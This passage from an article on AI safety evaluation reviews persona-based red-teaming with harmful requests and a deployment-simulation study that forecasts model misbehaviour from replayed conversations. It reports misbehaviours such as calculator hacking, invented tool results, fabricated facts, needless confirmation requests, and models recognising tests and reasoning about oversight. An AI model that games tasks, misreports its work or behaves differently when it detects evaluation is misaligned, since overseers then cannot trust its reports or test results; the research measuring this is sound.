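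An easier way to represent users in a search is to invent them. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as a particular person might phrase them, either an expert red-teamer or an ordinary user such as a yoga instructor. The target was also GPT-4o. When a language model invented personas to suit each request, the attack success rate was 23% for experts and 15% for ordinary users, compared with 11% for the same search without personas. The ordinary users' prompts were somewhat more varied. But the starting requests came from HarmBench, so the ordinary users were still asking for something harmful. A persona of this kind can change how a request sounds without making its goal more typical, and neither the personas nor their proportions came from records of users.

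### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give up the search altogether. Their method, developed at OpenAI, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Look through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
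4. Write fixed instructions for an automatic grader for each kind, and count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

If x stands for the whole conversation up to the user's message, then

forecast = Σ p_old(x) f_new(x)

real rate = Σ p_new(x) f_new(x)

The forecast is based on people's conversations with the old model, while the real rate is based on their later conversations with the new one. If usage barely changes and the test conditions match real ones, the forecast should be close to the real rate. Drawing old conversations at random reproduces their distribution, p_old(x), so nobody has to write it down.

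For the fictional bank, a random sample of 100,000 inputs would contain about 5,000 tax questions and ten garbled messages. It would produce around 430 failures, about 250 of them on tax questions. Apart from chance variation, these proportions would match those in deployment.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Their graders tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished work.

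### Real prompts that gave the wrong answer

OpenAI already tested new models on "challenging prompts", which are also real ChatGPT prompts, but ones it selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues checked how well each method predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common from one release to the next. In 13 cases the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

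This is the most direct evidence in the debate that plausible inputs are not enough. At best, a likelihood term could make a single prompt look like something a user sent. Users did send the challenging prompts, yet those prompts predicted the direction of change little better than chance.

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 cases per 100,000 replies in real use, and deployment simulation correctly predicted a fall. On the challenging prompts, the failure rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

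The bank example shows how real prompts can mislead in this way. Suppose the bank saves every input that makes its current assistant fail and tests the next version on them. Tax questions make up 58% of the saved set but only 5% of inputs in deployment. The next version cuts the failure rate on tax questions from 5% to 2.5% but raises it on questions about lost cards from 0.4% to 1.6%. On the saved inputs, the failure rate falls from 4.9% to 3.7%. In deployment, it rises from 0.43% to 0.60%, because a quarter of all inputs are about lost cards.

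The gap between 92% and 54% is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where the measured failure rate was zero for every model, so those prompts could not indicate any change. Excluding those three cases, simulation was right in nine of ten and the challenging prompts in seven of ten. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where the real rate hardly moved, simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16. The two sets may also differ in more than their proportions. For instance, OpenAI may have worked on exactly the failures that the challenging prompts exposed. A cleaner test would reweight the challenging prompts to match real traffic and see whether their predictions improved.

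Selection of this kind is still useful for finding failures efficiently. On its Alignment Research Blog, OpenAI describes LASER, a sampling method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick high-value data for safety evaluation. If the data are users' conversations, every item LASER picks is real, but the sample is no more representative of ordinary use than the challenging prompts are, unless the tester corrects for how the items were selected.

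### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues also compared forecast rates with real ones and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, and a method can score well just by getting that order roughly right. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecasts and the real rates. Using the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, in place of the forecasts gives about 0.87.

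Before looking at the outcomes, the team had registered a stricter test for GPT-5.4, which was whether the forecasts would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same as for GPT-5.2. Overall, they did not. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average error was no lower. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

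| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't use these figures to decide when to trust a forecast. Still, the figures suggest that simulation is most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is also when developers most need a warning.

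The simulation forecast the rates of six of nine kinds of misbehaviour more accurately than the challenging prompts did. The difference in average error was barely significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had to correct a mistake in the comparison after seeing the results.

The largest error, in the last row of the table, is for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas a forecast of no change would have been about three times too low. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own conversations, so that the inputs came from the right model and only the test environment differed from real use. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. The team suspects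 the main problem was that the test generated replies with different software from the live service, and has since fixed this.

With a perfect environment, using the old model's conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. Representative user messages therefore weren't enough either, because a model's behaviour also depends on its tools and settings.

Simulation did better at revealing that calculator hacking existed. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of simulated replies would have found it before release. But Williams and colleagues ran that audit afterwards, and the result covers only one fairly common behaviour. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They take this as evidence against any new kind with a rate above about 0.003%, assuming the audit detects everything that occurs at least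 ten times.

### Can a model tell the test from real use?

Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Most of the production conversations it mislabelled involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

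The traditional evaluations included a school mathematics competition and a coding benchmark built from real software issues. Their text is coherent, and people wrote much of it. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A likelihood term wouldn't remove such cues and might favour them, since exam questions follow familiar patterns.

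The team also measured how often GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight or testing. It reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of transcripts from evaluations of scheming and reward hacking, compared with 0.12% of production conversations. Its reasoning explicitly identified the situation as an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of the evaluation transcripts, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. In simulated deployments, all the rates, including the detector's, were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates.

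Detectability is a stricter test of plausibility than perplexity, because the detector's output depends on the task and its setting as well as the words. But like a likelihood score, it evaluates inputs one at a time, so it can't show whether a test set has the right mix of tasks.

Coding agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files, network services and the results of earlier commands. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools' responses, working with about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. A second copy of GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the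 simulator was given the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A stronger judge might still find differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

### Testing without private logs

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat as a substitute. They randomly sampled 100,000 conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, versus 50% for guessing.

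That is better than one might expect from conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024 with much weaker models. Some of the error must also be due to chance, because a behaviour with a rate of 2 per 100,000 would appear only about twice in a sample of this size. An outside group could use the method to compare several companies' models on the same conversations, which nobody can easily do with private logs.

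The result may not carry over to other companies, though. WildChat's volunteers used ChatGPT models, so their conversations may resemble OpenAI's traffic more than anyone else's. The experiment also doesn't cover coding agents. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect misbehaviour such as deception. Without it, the average error for those kinds of misbehaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

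Outside testers could also work at the company itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate OpenAI's models in a secure environment on its premises. A similar arrangement could let independent testers replay recent conversations without the logs leaving the company, if their access included user data.

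### What the records leave out

Privacy rules limit which conversations a tester may replay. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. Their sample represents the remaining traffic well, but people may discuss different things in temporary chats, and a model may fail differently when it reads an attached contract than when it answers a question.

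Usage also changes, because world events, new tools or the school year can all affect what people ask. The rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

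Random replay, like any random sampling, tends to miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling. Importance weights would be much easier to obtain here than in a search that writes its own prompts, because the tester decides how often to draw each conversation from the log. Both probabilities in the weight are therefore known, at least for the traffic that the log represents.

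Reweighting the log can't correct for inputs that aren't in it. When a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will start making requests that nobody made before, and some failures may occur only on those requests. Old conversations also contain few attempts to exploit an ability that did not yet exist. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to stress-test models for such cases, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed test sets and adversarial auditing.
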